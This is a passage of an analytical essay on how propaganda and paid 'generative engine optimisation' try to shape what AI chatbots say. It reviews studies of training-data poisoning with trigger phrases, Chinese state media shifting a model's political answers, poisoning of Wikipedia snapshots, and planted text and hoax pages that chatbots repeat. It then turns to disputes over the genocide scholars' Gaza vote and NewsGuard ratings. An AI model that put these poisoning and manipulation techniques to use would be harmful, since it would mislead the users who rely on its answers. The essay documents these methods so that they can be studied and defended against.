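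This makes the figure of 0.002% less reassuring. But making a model malfunction when a trigger phrase appears is different from changing its account of an event, so 40,000 Pravda pages are not necessarily 160 times as many as an attacker needs. In the experiment, only the 250 documents showed the models what should follow the trigger phrase. A model learns about the massacre in Bucha, however, from a great many accounts. If 100,000 documents described it accurately, 250 that denied it would be about 0.25% of the total, and the model would have to disregard the rest to adopt their version. A newly invented story is more like the trigger phrase, because it starts out in a data void. The experiment may therefore be a better guide to propaganda about invented events than about the causes of the war, although it tested neither.

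DFRLab's summary of the study goes further than the paper, claiming that 250 documents can compromise the answers of "even very large (13B parameters) and highly capable models." A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the Llama model in DFRLab's audit is 31 times larger. The documents also affected only answers that followed the trigger. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether the malfunction would survive the further training that developers give a model before release. Anthropic's summary calls the behaviour low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It adds that getting a page into the training data is harder for attackers than producing enough pages, which makes the filters more important than the number 250.

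### Documents that changed a model's answers

Better evidence that propaganda can change what a model says about politics comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) found long passages from a collection of about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. OpenAI and Anthropic models could also complete 3 to 10% of the distinctive phrases in this material, so it was probably in their training data.

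The researchers then further trained Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other texts had a weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy, while the version trained on 64,000 ordinary pages still called it an autocracy.

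This experiment compares models trained with and without the suspect material, as a test of training data should, and it measures opinions the models express without a trigger phrase. But the training on these articles was concentrated in a separate stage after the main training. The same 6,400 articles would probably have less effect if they were scattered among billions of pages.

Commercial models show a pattern consistent with propaganda in their training data. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked the Chinese answer no more often than chance. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of one language, models also tended to favour governments more in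 the local language where the press was less free. The researchers later found much the same in newer models. These comparisons cannot rule out other causes, such as sincere patriotism among people who write in Chinese, and the researchers say that none of their studies is decisive alone.

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. Beijing scripted the articles for newspaper readers, and they ended up in training data because they were free and plentiful. If they are right, decades of control over a country's press may unintentionally influence models more than a network built to flood them with propaganda.

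### Edits that outlive their correction

Propaganda can also enter training data through Wikipedia. AI developers generally train models on *snapshots*, copies of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at intervals. If a snapshot is taken before volunteers undo a false edit, it will still contain that edit after the live article is corrected.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an attacker who exploited this could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and the median estimate was 8.2%. They based these estimates on public records of past edits and corrections and made no edits themselves. They say such high percentages are unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits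 how fast people can edit and blocks abusers.

The finding suggests that edits that last for years, like those to AGRA's page, have less of an advantage over short-lived ones when the target is a model. An edit that volunteers remove the same day reaches few readers, but it could still end up in a model's training data. However, a developer that used a later snapshot would get the corrected text, and a model trained on several sources would also have correct statements of the fact in its training data.

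Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the weakness, and the researchers acknowledged it before the paper came out. Carlini's team recommended holding each snapshot back and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that on the English Wikipedia, a one-day delay would catch 90% of the bad edits that editors eventually revert, while a five-minute delay would catch 50%. They also reported a related weakness in ten image datasets, and the maintainers of six have adopted the check the team recommended. A delay would not catch a change that no volunteer notices, such as the altered deadline on AGRA's page.

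### Who writes the blocklist

DFRLab's preferred remedy is to audit archives such as Common Crawl and remove harmful material before training. Tilde did this for TildeOpen in two stages. It first discarded every page from web domains on public blocklists or its own. These domains included outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network, and sites that Latvia's National Electronic Mass Media Council had restricted. The developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort that text into 200 groups by topic. They then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

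Bergmanis and colleagues describe obeying the EU restrictions as a legal obligation and "not a research decision or an editorial choice." That obligation covers the sanctioned sites, but Tilde chose to write its own lists and to delete whole topics. It justifies the deletions by arguing that Russia imprisons people for opposing the war, so Russian text on the subject overwhelmingly gives the government's view, while the other languages in the dataset offer a range of opinion. This is a serious argument, since censorship slants the data before any developer touches it. However, the developers also support it with NewsGuard's figures for the Pravda network's output and for chatbots' errors, both of which are less reliable than they sound.

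Deleting by topic also removes writing by the Kremlin's opponents. A Russian exile's report on Bucha would be as likely to fall into a deleted group as an RT article denying the massacre. The developers admit that they may have lost social and cultural nuance. They did not test the finished model for political bias, so nobody knows whether the filter made its answers more accurate.

A list of blocked sites is also a reference authority, because the developer accepts the list-writer's judgment of thousands of sites without reading them. Users can't see which sources were left out, since the model has no record of them comparable to a Wikipedia article's edit history. A Russian company could apply Tilde's method to its own regulator's list of "fakes" about the war and produce a model trained without reports of the killings in Bucha.

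Reclassifying one media organization can change the labels on millions of pages. Li and colleagues took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control their media. In 2025 the database changed its rating of the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so they counted about 9.2 million archived English pages as controlled, including those written when the database rated the agency independent. The new label may well be right for 2025. But a developer who deleted everything from "controlled" outlets would lose decades of reporting because of a recent change in how the agency is run.

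Blocking websites by address misses most copies of propaganda in training data, as it does in web searches. Only 12% of the CulturaX documents that matched Chinese state material came from a known government or news site. A filter that compared the text itself, as the researchers did, could find many of the rest. But it would need a collection of known propaganda, and somebody would have to decide what belongs in it.

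### Whether only retraining can repair a model

DFRLab cites the study of 250 documents just before claiming that the only fix for harmful content in a model is "a full (and extremely expensive) retrain," but the study does not support that claim. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch to German after a trigger almost every time. When they continued training it on clean text, the attack gradually became less reliable. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the planted documents, and they conclude that clean training may eventually remove such behaviour in some settings. Schuster and colleagues also found that extra training could greatly reduce a model's tendency to favour repeated claims, without rebuilding the model.

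Other results are less encouraging. Souly and colleagues review earlier research in which some planted behaviours survived the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the Chinese experiment, the researchers trained the model on state news and then gave it standard assistant training in English, but its answers in Chinese still favoured the government. Waight and colleagues also cite evidence that the influence of particular training material is difficult to remove without damaging a model's general quality.

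A developer can often reduce a fault it knows about, and it can let the chatbot search for current sources instead of relying on what it learned in training. The developer is much less likely to correct a slant it has not found, especially in a language its staff do not read. Developers regularly train new models and can filter the data better each time, but people who have downloaded an older open-weight model can keep using it for years.

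## Firms that sell influence over AI answers

Firms now charge companies, politicians and governments to make chatbots name, cite or favour them. They usually call this service *generative engine optimisation*, or GEO. A generative engine is a system, such as ChatGPT with search, that finds web pages and writes an answer from them. These firms explicitly aim to influence AI answers, whereas China's government scripted its news for newspaper readers, and nobody has shown that the Pravda network's operators had language models in mind. Some of this work is old search-engine marketing under a new name, but clients are paying specifically to change what chatbots tell people. That is more direct evidence than anything from Wikipedia that people make new attempts to influence sources because AI systems rely on them. It is harder to tell how many of the attempts are deceptive, or how many succeed.

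### The paper that named the trade

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* and tested nine ways of changing a web page. For each of 1,000 test questions, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and had it write an answer that cited them. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, in one of the nine ways, and generated the answer again.

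Their main measure of visibility was a page's share of the answer. They counted the words in the sentences that cited the page, giving less weight to later sentences, so text in the last sentence counted about 37% as much as text at the very start. The five pages' shares add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose.

| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 19.3% |
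| Add quotations | 27.2% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% |
| Adopt an authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5% |
| Repeat keywords from the question | 17.7% |

Adding quotations raised the share by 41% in relative terms, which is the source of the "up to 40%" figure that GEO firms often quote. Repeating keywords, an old trick for search engines, lowered the share. In a smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, quotations produced a 22% gain.

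Pages low in Google's results benefited most. When the researchers added citations to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page's visibility rose by 115% and the top page's fell by 30%. They saw this as good news for small businesses that cannot compete with large companies on Google, but an obscure propaganda site would benefit in the same way.

The experiment also did little to ensure that the additions were true. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriting model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an article about robots and jobs, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%. The paper describes such edits as adding no substantial new information, but a new statistic is new information, and a false one might have raised visibility just as much.

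### Why a gain in the laboratory can vanish

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) calls the effectiveness of GEO contested. The fullest account of why comes from Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies. Aggarwal and colleagues handed the model the client's page, whereas on the real web a page has to get through several stages first:

chance of a citation = P(the system searches) × P(the search finds the page) × P(the answer cites the page, once found)

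In one audit that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT did not search in 57.8% of runs. Suppose that when it does search, it finds a client's page 10% of the time, and that it cites the page in 20% of those cases. The chance of a citation in any run is then 42.2% × 10% × 20%, or 0.84%. A rewrite of the page that raises the citation rate from 20% to 28% lifts the overall chance to 1.18%. But if the same rewrite also makes the page harder to find, so that only 7% of searches return it, the overall chance is 0.83%, slightly lower than before the client paid for the rewrite.

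SAGEO Arena, a 2026 simulation with 171,003 documents, included the search stage that earlier tests had left out. In the simulation, rewriting the body of a page reduced its presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and its final citations by 6%. AutoGEO, an automated rewriting method, had beaten earlier techniques in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), but according to Martinez it could cause even larger losses there when applied to the body text alone.

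General rules of thumb have performed poorly in tests. Another benchmark, C-SEO Bench, tested 54 combinations of method and subject area, and only three produced a significant improvement. None of the three involved answering questions, and the gains shrank as more competitors adopted the same methods. *E-GEO* (2025) tested 15 rules for product listings, and by Martinez's account, ten had no effect or did harm. However, a program that searched for better rewriting instructions outperformed all 15, so a skilled firm may achieve more than the standard advice does.

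The best-supported way to get cited is to answer the user's question directly. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports that a page's general quality is only weakly related to the order of citations, while its relevance to the question matters much more. Martinez describes an experiment in which models favoured pages that closely matched the question, often over pages with scientific references or a neutral tone. Honest publishers can use this method, as can anyone willing to write a page for every question a chatbot user might ask.

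Any success may also be brief. Over two months, only 18% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews stayed the same, compared with 45% in its ordinary results. Answers to the same question can cite different pages on the same day, so a client who checks once before the work and once after can mistake random variation for improvement. On one website, visits from ChatGPT multiplied by 5.7 after the owner optimised some pages, but visits to the untouched pages multiplied by 3.5 because more people were using ChatGPT. A comparison that allowed for this growth put the extra effect at 1.8 times, but a further check could not rule out chance. Martinez found no technique that had a lasting effect across several chatbots on whether they find a page or on what users then do.

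### The hot dog champion

AI answers are much easier to influence on topics nobody else has written about. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a page on a personal website ranking tech journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat, with Germain first. Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that within 24 hours, Google's Gemini repeated the page almost word for word, both in its app and in AI Overviews. ChatGPT also presented the claim as true, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

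Gizmodo later asked Google the same question and got an AI Overview stating that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. Google may have corrected that one answer or improved how it handles such pages generally. The story's publicity may also have changed the answer, because a search could now find articles explaining the hoax. So the corrected answer does not show that a similar page on another subject would fail.

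Germain's subject was a harmless data void, but companies do much the same with their products. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalled a study of questions about the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Germain pointed out that someone who visits such a page can see who wrote it and suspect bias. A chatbot's summary can leave out who wrote the page.

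More aggressive techniques use text addressed to the model itself. Martinez describes an experiment in which researchers planted text designed to manipulate a model's preferences, raising how often an AI system recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. *E-GEO* found that a short instruction telling the model to watch for questionable content made overt manipulation a disadvantage and pushed the optimised text towards ordinary prose. That defence would be much less useful against a page like Germain's, which could mislead a model with a plain false statement.

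### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

The clearest government example comes from filings under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do publicity work in the United States for foreign governments to register and disclose their contracts. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on September 18, 2025. The State of Israel hired the firm through the German branch of the advertising company Havas. According to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025), the contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of the year.

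The contract described a national campaign against antisemitism. Greatreporter's *What Exactly Is Israel Doing to Influence AI Bot Responses* (2026) lists the monthly requirements, which included at least 100 original pieces of content, 5,000 variants of them, 20 new web pages aimed at priority search terms, and 50 million advertising impressions. The firm had to tailor 80% of the content to Generation Z. The contract also called for the "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations."

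Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, reports a December 2025 filing for $9 million. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement for $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million. News reports put the overall total at $46.5 million, which equals these two sums plus the original $6 million. If reporters added the three, they counted the $9 million on top of the original $6 million, although Poulson describes it as an increase in the original contract's value.

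Nobody outside the project knows how much of this money was for influencing chatbots. The June agreement labels every payment "Digital Advertising" and does not mention AI. Headlines saying Israel paid $46.5 million to train chatbots are therefore misleading, but the 2025 contract clearly shows that influencing them was one of the aims.

Parscale's firm set up at least 11 websites. Allyvia covers the benefits of the US-Israeli alliance, Justorium argues that Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza is lawful, and FactSignal offers rebuttals of criticism. The campaign also disparages a rival source, with Justorium accusing Wikipedia's editors of coordinated bias against Israel. Most of the sites attract only a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). Many Allyvia pages contain short claims, summaries of key points,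 and questions phrased much as a chatbot user might type them.

### Whether the campaign has changed any answers

The Quincy Institute's article, first published by Drop Site News, has "It's Working" in its headline. In one test, summarised by Greatreporter, Drop Site asked Perplexity whether the United States would gain from working more closely with Israel's military. Perplexity answered yes and listed Allyvia first among its sources. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* describes its reporters' earlier, failed attempts to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. The results are compatible because the two outlets tested different chatbots.

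A citation of Allyvia is weak evidence that Allyvia changed the answer. Many American politicians and think tanks also favour closer military cooperation with Israel, so Perplexity's answer might have been yes even without the site. A better test would be to ask the same question many times, with the network's pages available and with them blocked, and compare the answers. Clock Tower X tested its approach on a simulated AI system and may have tried something similar. It told Axios it was "seeing success" but declined to provide data.

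Training data is a less likely route so far. Drop Site counted 913 captures of ten of the sites in the Common Crawl archive between January and June 2026, whereas DFRLab found about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site.

Parscale told the Washington Examiner that the work was fully disclosed, corrected false claims by Iran, and was "ethical and critical" given how AI shapes public understanding. Anthropic told the newspaper that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources and tries to make them rarer. OpenAI did not respond, and Google declined to comment.

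### An institute made for citation

A second Israeli project went further and created something that looks like a reference authority. Piro, a New York media company, set up the Hanover Institute for Public Policy for the Israeli government's advertising agency. The institute publishes unsigned "data reports" with statistics, footnotes and titles such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" It released more than 30 on each of two consecutive days in August 2026.

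The Jerusalem Post found two work orders in Piro's filings, one for $900,000 of video and digital content and another for $100,000 of "fact-based" content. The orders do not show how much went to the institute. Piro's filing does not state an aim of influencing AI, but other evidence suggests one. Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", according to The Siasat Daily's *Israel seeks to influence AI responses on Gaza*. One of Piro's subcontractors, Hai Tran, runs Res, a company that helps brands get more recommendations from AI models.

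Arab News' *How Israel is trying to shape what AI tells users about Gaza* reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity both cited the institute when Politico's reporters asked neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post asked "Is the IDF the most moral army?", a question about Israel's military that closely matches one of the institute's titles. Perplexity relied heavily on the institute, while Claude and Gemini did not cite it. The institute had existed for only weeks, so these citations show how quickly a new source can gain some of the standing that older institutions took years to earn.

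Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says the company was hired to put accurate, sourced information on the public record. The institute's website discloses who pays for it and does not call the institute independent or neutral. The institute is more candid than the Wikipedia editors who worked for Portland's clients.

Israel may stand out partly because its American contractors had to file their contracts. A government that uses its own staff, or hires a firm with no US operation, has nothing to file. Journalists, for instance, revealed the Social Design Agency's plan to "train" six AI platforms for Russia. Still, Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the campaign group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that he had "never heard of" any foreign or domestic lobby manipulating search results.

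### Candidates, Reddit and reviews

Politicians are buying similar services. The Texas firm Visigent prepared a slide presentation for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. The firm proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and content on YouTube and Reddit. It would track the chatbots' answers and keep revising the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. Fees for such services range from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands for consulting and advertising.

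Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, and there is no evidence that it carried out the plan. Visigent has six political campaigns as clients but would not name them. Its chief executive, Thomas Howell, said candidates who do not supply the right information cannot know what AI systems will "grab onto". His argument is a fair defence of publishing a clear policy page, but a weaker defence of posting on Reddit if readers cannot tell that a campaign paid for the posts.

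The presentation justified using Reddit by saying that chatbots give it disproportionate weight. The seller chose a target because AI relies on it, as we would expect from the argument about reliance. The advice may have been out of date by the time Reuters published it in October, since ChatGPT was by then citing Reddit far less often. Any posts sellers have already planted will stay on Reddit for its human readers.

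The best-documented purchase of forum posts for chatbots to find is the $14 order that Liu and colleagues placed for their experiment. Fake reviews are an obvious next step. One attack in Martinez's survey can generate them to promote a product, but its designers tested it on a fixed list of ten products, not on the open web.

Regulators could apply some existing rules. A US Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans buying and selling fake consumer reviews and bars companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law prohibits businesses from helping others mislead consumers with sham transactions. A seller who plants fake reviews for a chatbot to use still deceives the shoppers who read the chatbot's answer. Political content is harder to regulate under consumer law, and the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)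 requires disclosure on the material itself but not in a chatbot's summary of it.

### Where publicity becomes deception

A hospital is practising GEO when it rewrites a confusing page about vaccine side effects so that chatbots can quote it correctly, and everyone benefits. Martinez proposes four tests to distinguish such work from manipulation. The rewritten page must keep the facts and qualifications accurate, use genuine statistics and reviews, contain no hidden instructions to the model, and disclose any commercial interest while treating competitors fairly.

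Germain's page fails the second test, as would a page with an invented statistic about robots. A company that ranks itself first on its own blog may pass the first three but is likely to fail the fourth unless it clearly discloses its interest. The Israeli sites are harder to classify. They disclose their sponsor at the foot of the page, but whether users learn of it also depends on the chatbot, which can extract one paragraph and omit the disclosure. When Drop Site asked about recent material on PaxPoint, another site in the network, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the connection to Israel's government, while Perplexity and Copilot did not.

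Martinez's tests also apply to only one page at a time. A government could publish 30 accurate, well-sourced and properly labelled reports a day, choosing only questions whose answers favour it. Each report might pass, yet together they could crowd out less convenient facts. Newspaper editors and librarians limit this kind of advocacy by deciding how much of it to include. A chatbot that picks sources mainly for how closely they match the question gives an advantage to whoever has covered the most questions.

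## Bodies that certify genocide and rate news

Piro created a new institute for chatbots to cite, but governments and activists can also try to influence established experts. An AI system might consult genocide scholars to decide which positions count as denial, or a rating company to decide which news sites to leave out of a search. Turkey's government paid for an institute whose director secretly helped it dispute a genocide, an association of genocide scholars let anyone who paid its dues vote on Gaza, and US officials restricted the customers of the news rater NewsGuard. None of these disputes began as an attempt to influence chatbots.

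### A letter with two extra enclosures

From 1915 the Ottoman government killed more than a million Armenians. Historians widely agree that this was genocide, and Turkey denies it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton mentioned the killings in seven places in *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), which together fill about one of the book's 561 pages. In October 1990 Turkey's ambassador in Washington, Nüzhet Kandemir, wrote to Lifton to object. By mistake, the envelope also contained a draft of the letter and a memo to the ambassador. Heath Lowry, a historian who ran the Institute of Turkish Studies in Washington, had written both. *Professional Ethics and the Denial of Armenian Genocide* (Smith, Markusen and Lifton, 1995) includes all three documents in full.

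Lowry's memo said he had read the book at the ambassador's request. He thought Lifton was a poor target, because Lifton could "quite justifiably" answer by pointing to his sources. "Our problem", Lowry wrote, was with the scholars Lifton had relied on, Vahakn Dadrian, Helen Fein and Leo Kuper, because later books on the Holocaust would go on citing them. He complained that he had repeatedly raised this with officials in Ankara and that no scholar had yet published a reply. Discrediting one widely cited work can affect everything that relies on it, including a chatbot's summary of the literature.

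The ambassador signed Lowry's draft with only small changes. The letter told Lifton that scholars "hotly debated" the events, and it recommended the work of two American experts, Justin McCarthy and Lowry. Without the extra enclosures, Lifton could not have known that Lowry had drafted the letter.

Smith and colleagues also argue that Lowry and the ambassador privately knew the genocide had happened. They point out that the memo first calls it "so-called" and later drops the qualifier. This is weaker evidence, because the later phrases describe chapters in Fein's and Kuper's books, and Lowry may have been using those authors' own term.

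### Lowry's defence and the Princeton chair

The Turkish government set up the institute in 1982 with a $3 million grant. The institute funded scholars and universities to research Turkey, and also received money from American arms manufacturers. In 1994 Lowry moved to Princeton University to take a chair in Turkish studies that Turkey had helped to endow. Smith and colleagues put the Turkish grant at $1.5 million, while Times Higher Education reported $750,000. A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Letters* (1996) suggests why the figures differ. Turkey's parliament had voted $3 million for four chairs, or $750,000 each, provided the universities matched it, which would bring each endowment to $1.5 million.

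Lowry refused to speak to the Chronicle of Higher Education when it covered the affair, according to an openly hostile article from MERIP (1996), a Middle East research group. He later apologised for writing the letter and said he had "goofed", but he did not accept that the killings were genocide. His critics report that he promised to change his mind if he found proof in the Ottoman archives.

Timothy Childs, who taught Ottoman history at two American universities, and Edgard Romig, a clergyman, defended Lowry in the Princeton Alumni Weekly. They wrote that nobody denied that terrible massacres had occurred, but that much of the Ottoman archive was still uncatalogued, few people could read its script, and scholars had yet to examine Russian and Armenian records. They pointed out that American universities had long neglected the field, which is a good reason to welcome money for it. Lowry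 may also have held his views before anyone paid him, and a government is entitled to consult historians who agree with it.

The Holocaust historian Deborah Lipstadt and other scholars and writers replied in the same issue that Lowry's promise ignored the existing evidence. They cited reports made during the killings by German and Austrian officials, whose governments were Ottoman allies, as well as the records of postwar Ottoman trials and the testimony of survivors. Even if Lowry was sincere, his secrecy was a problem, because readers can make allowances for a historian's work advising a government only if they know about it. Lowry's institute presented itself as a scholarly body, and the letter presented him as an independent expert.

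It is less clear that Turkey influenced Princeton. The university chose Lowry from a list of 20 names and called the appointment "totally above board", Times Higher Education reported. Avram Udovitch, a former department chairman, said it had rewarded academic excellence. Lipstadt and the other critics said they had never accused Princeton of appointing Lowry in exchange for money.

Armeniapedia's *The Heath Lowry Affair*, a page by campaigners against the appointment, says that the holder of the chair had to have done research in Turkish archives, and that Turkey decided who could use them. If that is right, the government could exclude candidates without contacting the hiring committee. Rouben Adalian, a historian at an Armenian American lobby group, said in The Harvard Crimson (1995) that he had no problem with a Turkish chair, but objected to an arrangement that gave the donor influence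 over it. Lowry left in 2013, and an opinion piece in The Daily Princetonian (2025) noted that nobody had held the chair since.

There is stronger evidence that Turkey had power over the institute. Donald Quataert, a historian who chaired its board from 2001, wrote in a book review that the fate of the Armenians readily met the UN definition of genocide. He resigned in December 2006. By his account, the ambassador had told him that the institute might lose its funding unless he retracted the statement or stepped down. Turkey's embassy denied pressuring him, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Turkey Denies Pressure on SUNY Professor*. Quataert also said board members had believed the money was in an irrevocable trust until they found that Turkey could take it back. Several members left in protest. Turkey ended its funding in 2015, and the institute closed in 2020.

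### The genocide scholars vote on Gaza

The International Association of Genocide Scholars has publicly opposed denial of the Armenian genocide. Its *Scholars Denying Armenian Genocide* (2019) criticised McCarthy, the other expert in the ambassador's letter, for working with the Turkish government. It cited the article by Smith and colleagues and quoted Lipstadt's view that deniers try to convince people that the story has another side "when there is no other side". A developer that consulted the association about Armenia would get an answer most historians share.

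In 2025 the association passed a resolution stating that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. Its president, Melanie O'Brien, a professor of international law, called it "a definitive statement from experts" in the field, according to *Israel committing genocide in Gaza, world's top scholars on the crime say*, a press report reposted by AURDIP. ABC News (2025) reported that Israel's foreign ministry called the resolution an embarrassment and said it relied on "Hamas's campaign of lies".

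Jewish Insider (2025) reported that 129 of the association's more than 500 members voted, with 108 in favour, 18 against and three abstaining. The Associated Press (2025) had reported that 86% of voters supported the resolution, which matches these figures if abstentions are excluded. It later issued a clarification adding the turnout, 28%, which the association had not released at first. A turnout of 28% would imply about 460 members rather than more than 500, but turnout exceeded the 20% that the association requires on either count.

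Low turnout does not show that most members disagreed. With 500 members, 371 did not vote, and about 63% of them would have to oppose the resolution for a majority of the whole membership to oppose it. That is possible, but the vote can't confirm it or rule it out. The vote does show strong support among the members who took part. The Media Line's *Only 28% of Scholars Association's Members Voted on Gaza Genocide Resolution* criticizes major news outlets for presenting the resolution as a consensus of the world's genocide experts.

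### Who could join, and who did

Critics objected even more strongly to who was allowed to vote. Sara Brown, a former board member with a doctorate in genocide studies who works for the American Jewish Committee, an advocacy group, told the Washington Free Beacon that "as long as you've paid your dues, you can vote." Brown sat on the association's advisory committee and said nobody had ever asked her to vet new members. The members include artists and activists as well as academics. Brown also said the leadership had pushed the resolution through without the usual debate. Tress reports in *Genocide scholar says group pushed through Israel condemnation without debate* that the association said the vote followed its bylaws and standard procedure.

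After the vote, pro-Israel activists showed how easy it was to join the association. The Times of Israel's *Pro-Israel activists join genocide scholars group, highlighting open entry for non-experts* describes one who registered as "Adolf Hitler" and joined the women's caucus. Others used the names of the Cookie Monster and a Star Wars villain, or opened accounts for their dogs. The association's site at first listed them as active members. Elliot Malin, a lawyer who chaired a state council on Holocaust education, also joined, and said the association revoked his membership without explanation.

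The association replied that it had always welcomed civil society practitioners as well as academics. This is reasonable for a society that organises conferences, since human rights investigators and museum staff may know a lot about genocide. But it fits badly with O'Brien's description of the resolution as a definitive statement from experts.

The activists joined after the vote, so they proved that outsiders could join but not that outsiders had decided the result. No evidence has emerged that anyone organised a similar effort beforehand. Salo Aizenberg, a critic of the resolution, found at least 80 members from Iraq on an archived membership list and asked whether they might have dominated the vote, but told The Jewish Chronicle that it was "hard to say" because the association had not disclosed who voted. A member's country is also poor evidence that they lack expertise, especially if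 that country is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's government massacred Kurds and Islamic State later committed genocide against the Yazidis.

The potential weakness is still serious. If a simple majority decides, 91 more votes against would have defeated the resolution by raising the opposition from 18 to 109. A future campaign on either side of any dispute could recruit that many people, who would only have to pay their dues and vote.

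After the fake registrations, the association deactivated the joke profiles and temporarily blocked new members. It also took down its public list of members, The Times of Israel reported. Its officers were receiving hate mail, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency, so it had reason to protect its members. But hiding the list made it harder for outsiders to check who could vote. None of these steps changed the voting rights of existing members who were not scholars.

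The critics' own list of names was also disputed. Scholars for Truth about Genocide (2025) published a letter asking the association to retract the resolution, and more than 500 people were listed as signatories. Some academics then said that the organisers had added their names without permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics say names added to Israel-Gaza letter ‘without consent’*. Comparing the number of supporters on each side is therefore unreliable, because the expertise of the members who voted is uncertain and so are the petition's signatures.

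### Why the vote cannot settle the question

The association's conclusion could be right or wrong regardless of how well it ran the vote or how expert the voters were. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Whether Israel acted with that intent depends on orders, statements by officials and the conduct of the war, not on how many members voted.

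Readers can examine some of the association's reasoning in its published resolution. For example, the *IAGS Resolution on Gaza* (2025) argues that targeting children can indicate an intent to destroy a group, citing a declaration that six countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, made in a case about Myanmar. Because this standard comes from an earlier case, it is some evidence against the charge that the association invented one for Israel. But applying it to Gaza requires showing that Israeli forces targeted children, which Israel denies.

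Opponents have also given reasons. A dissenting member wrote in The Forward that the resolution relied on biased sources, including Amnesty International, which the writer accused of changing the definition of genocide to fit its case. Others can check that accusation by comparing Amnesty's definition with the Genocide Convention and court rulings. Complaints about dog owners and turnout are relevant to how much weight the association's name should carry, but not to whether its argument is correct.

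The vote also differs from the rulings on Srebrenica. The courts heard witnesses and let both sides challenge the evidence, whereas the association's members voted on a text. An accurate chatbot would say that a large majority of the members who voted supported the resolution. Saying that "genocide scholars have ruled" would give the vote more authority than the procedure justifies. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the genocide charge because the association's membership is open.

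### How NewsGuard rates a site

NewsGuard employs journalists to grade news sites on nine pass-or-fail criteria worth a total of 100 points. A site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 for correcting its errors and 7.5 for disclosing its ownership and financing. NewsGuard advises readers to be cautious about sites that score below 60.

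A site that fails only on corrections and ownership scores 80. If a reviewer also decides that the site repeatedly publishes false content, its score drops to 58. A reader can easily check whether a site names its owner, but a reviewer has to judge how many false stories count as "repeatedly". Political bias could affect that judgment even if the criteria are neutral.

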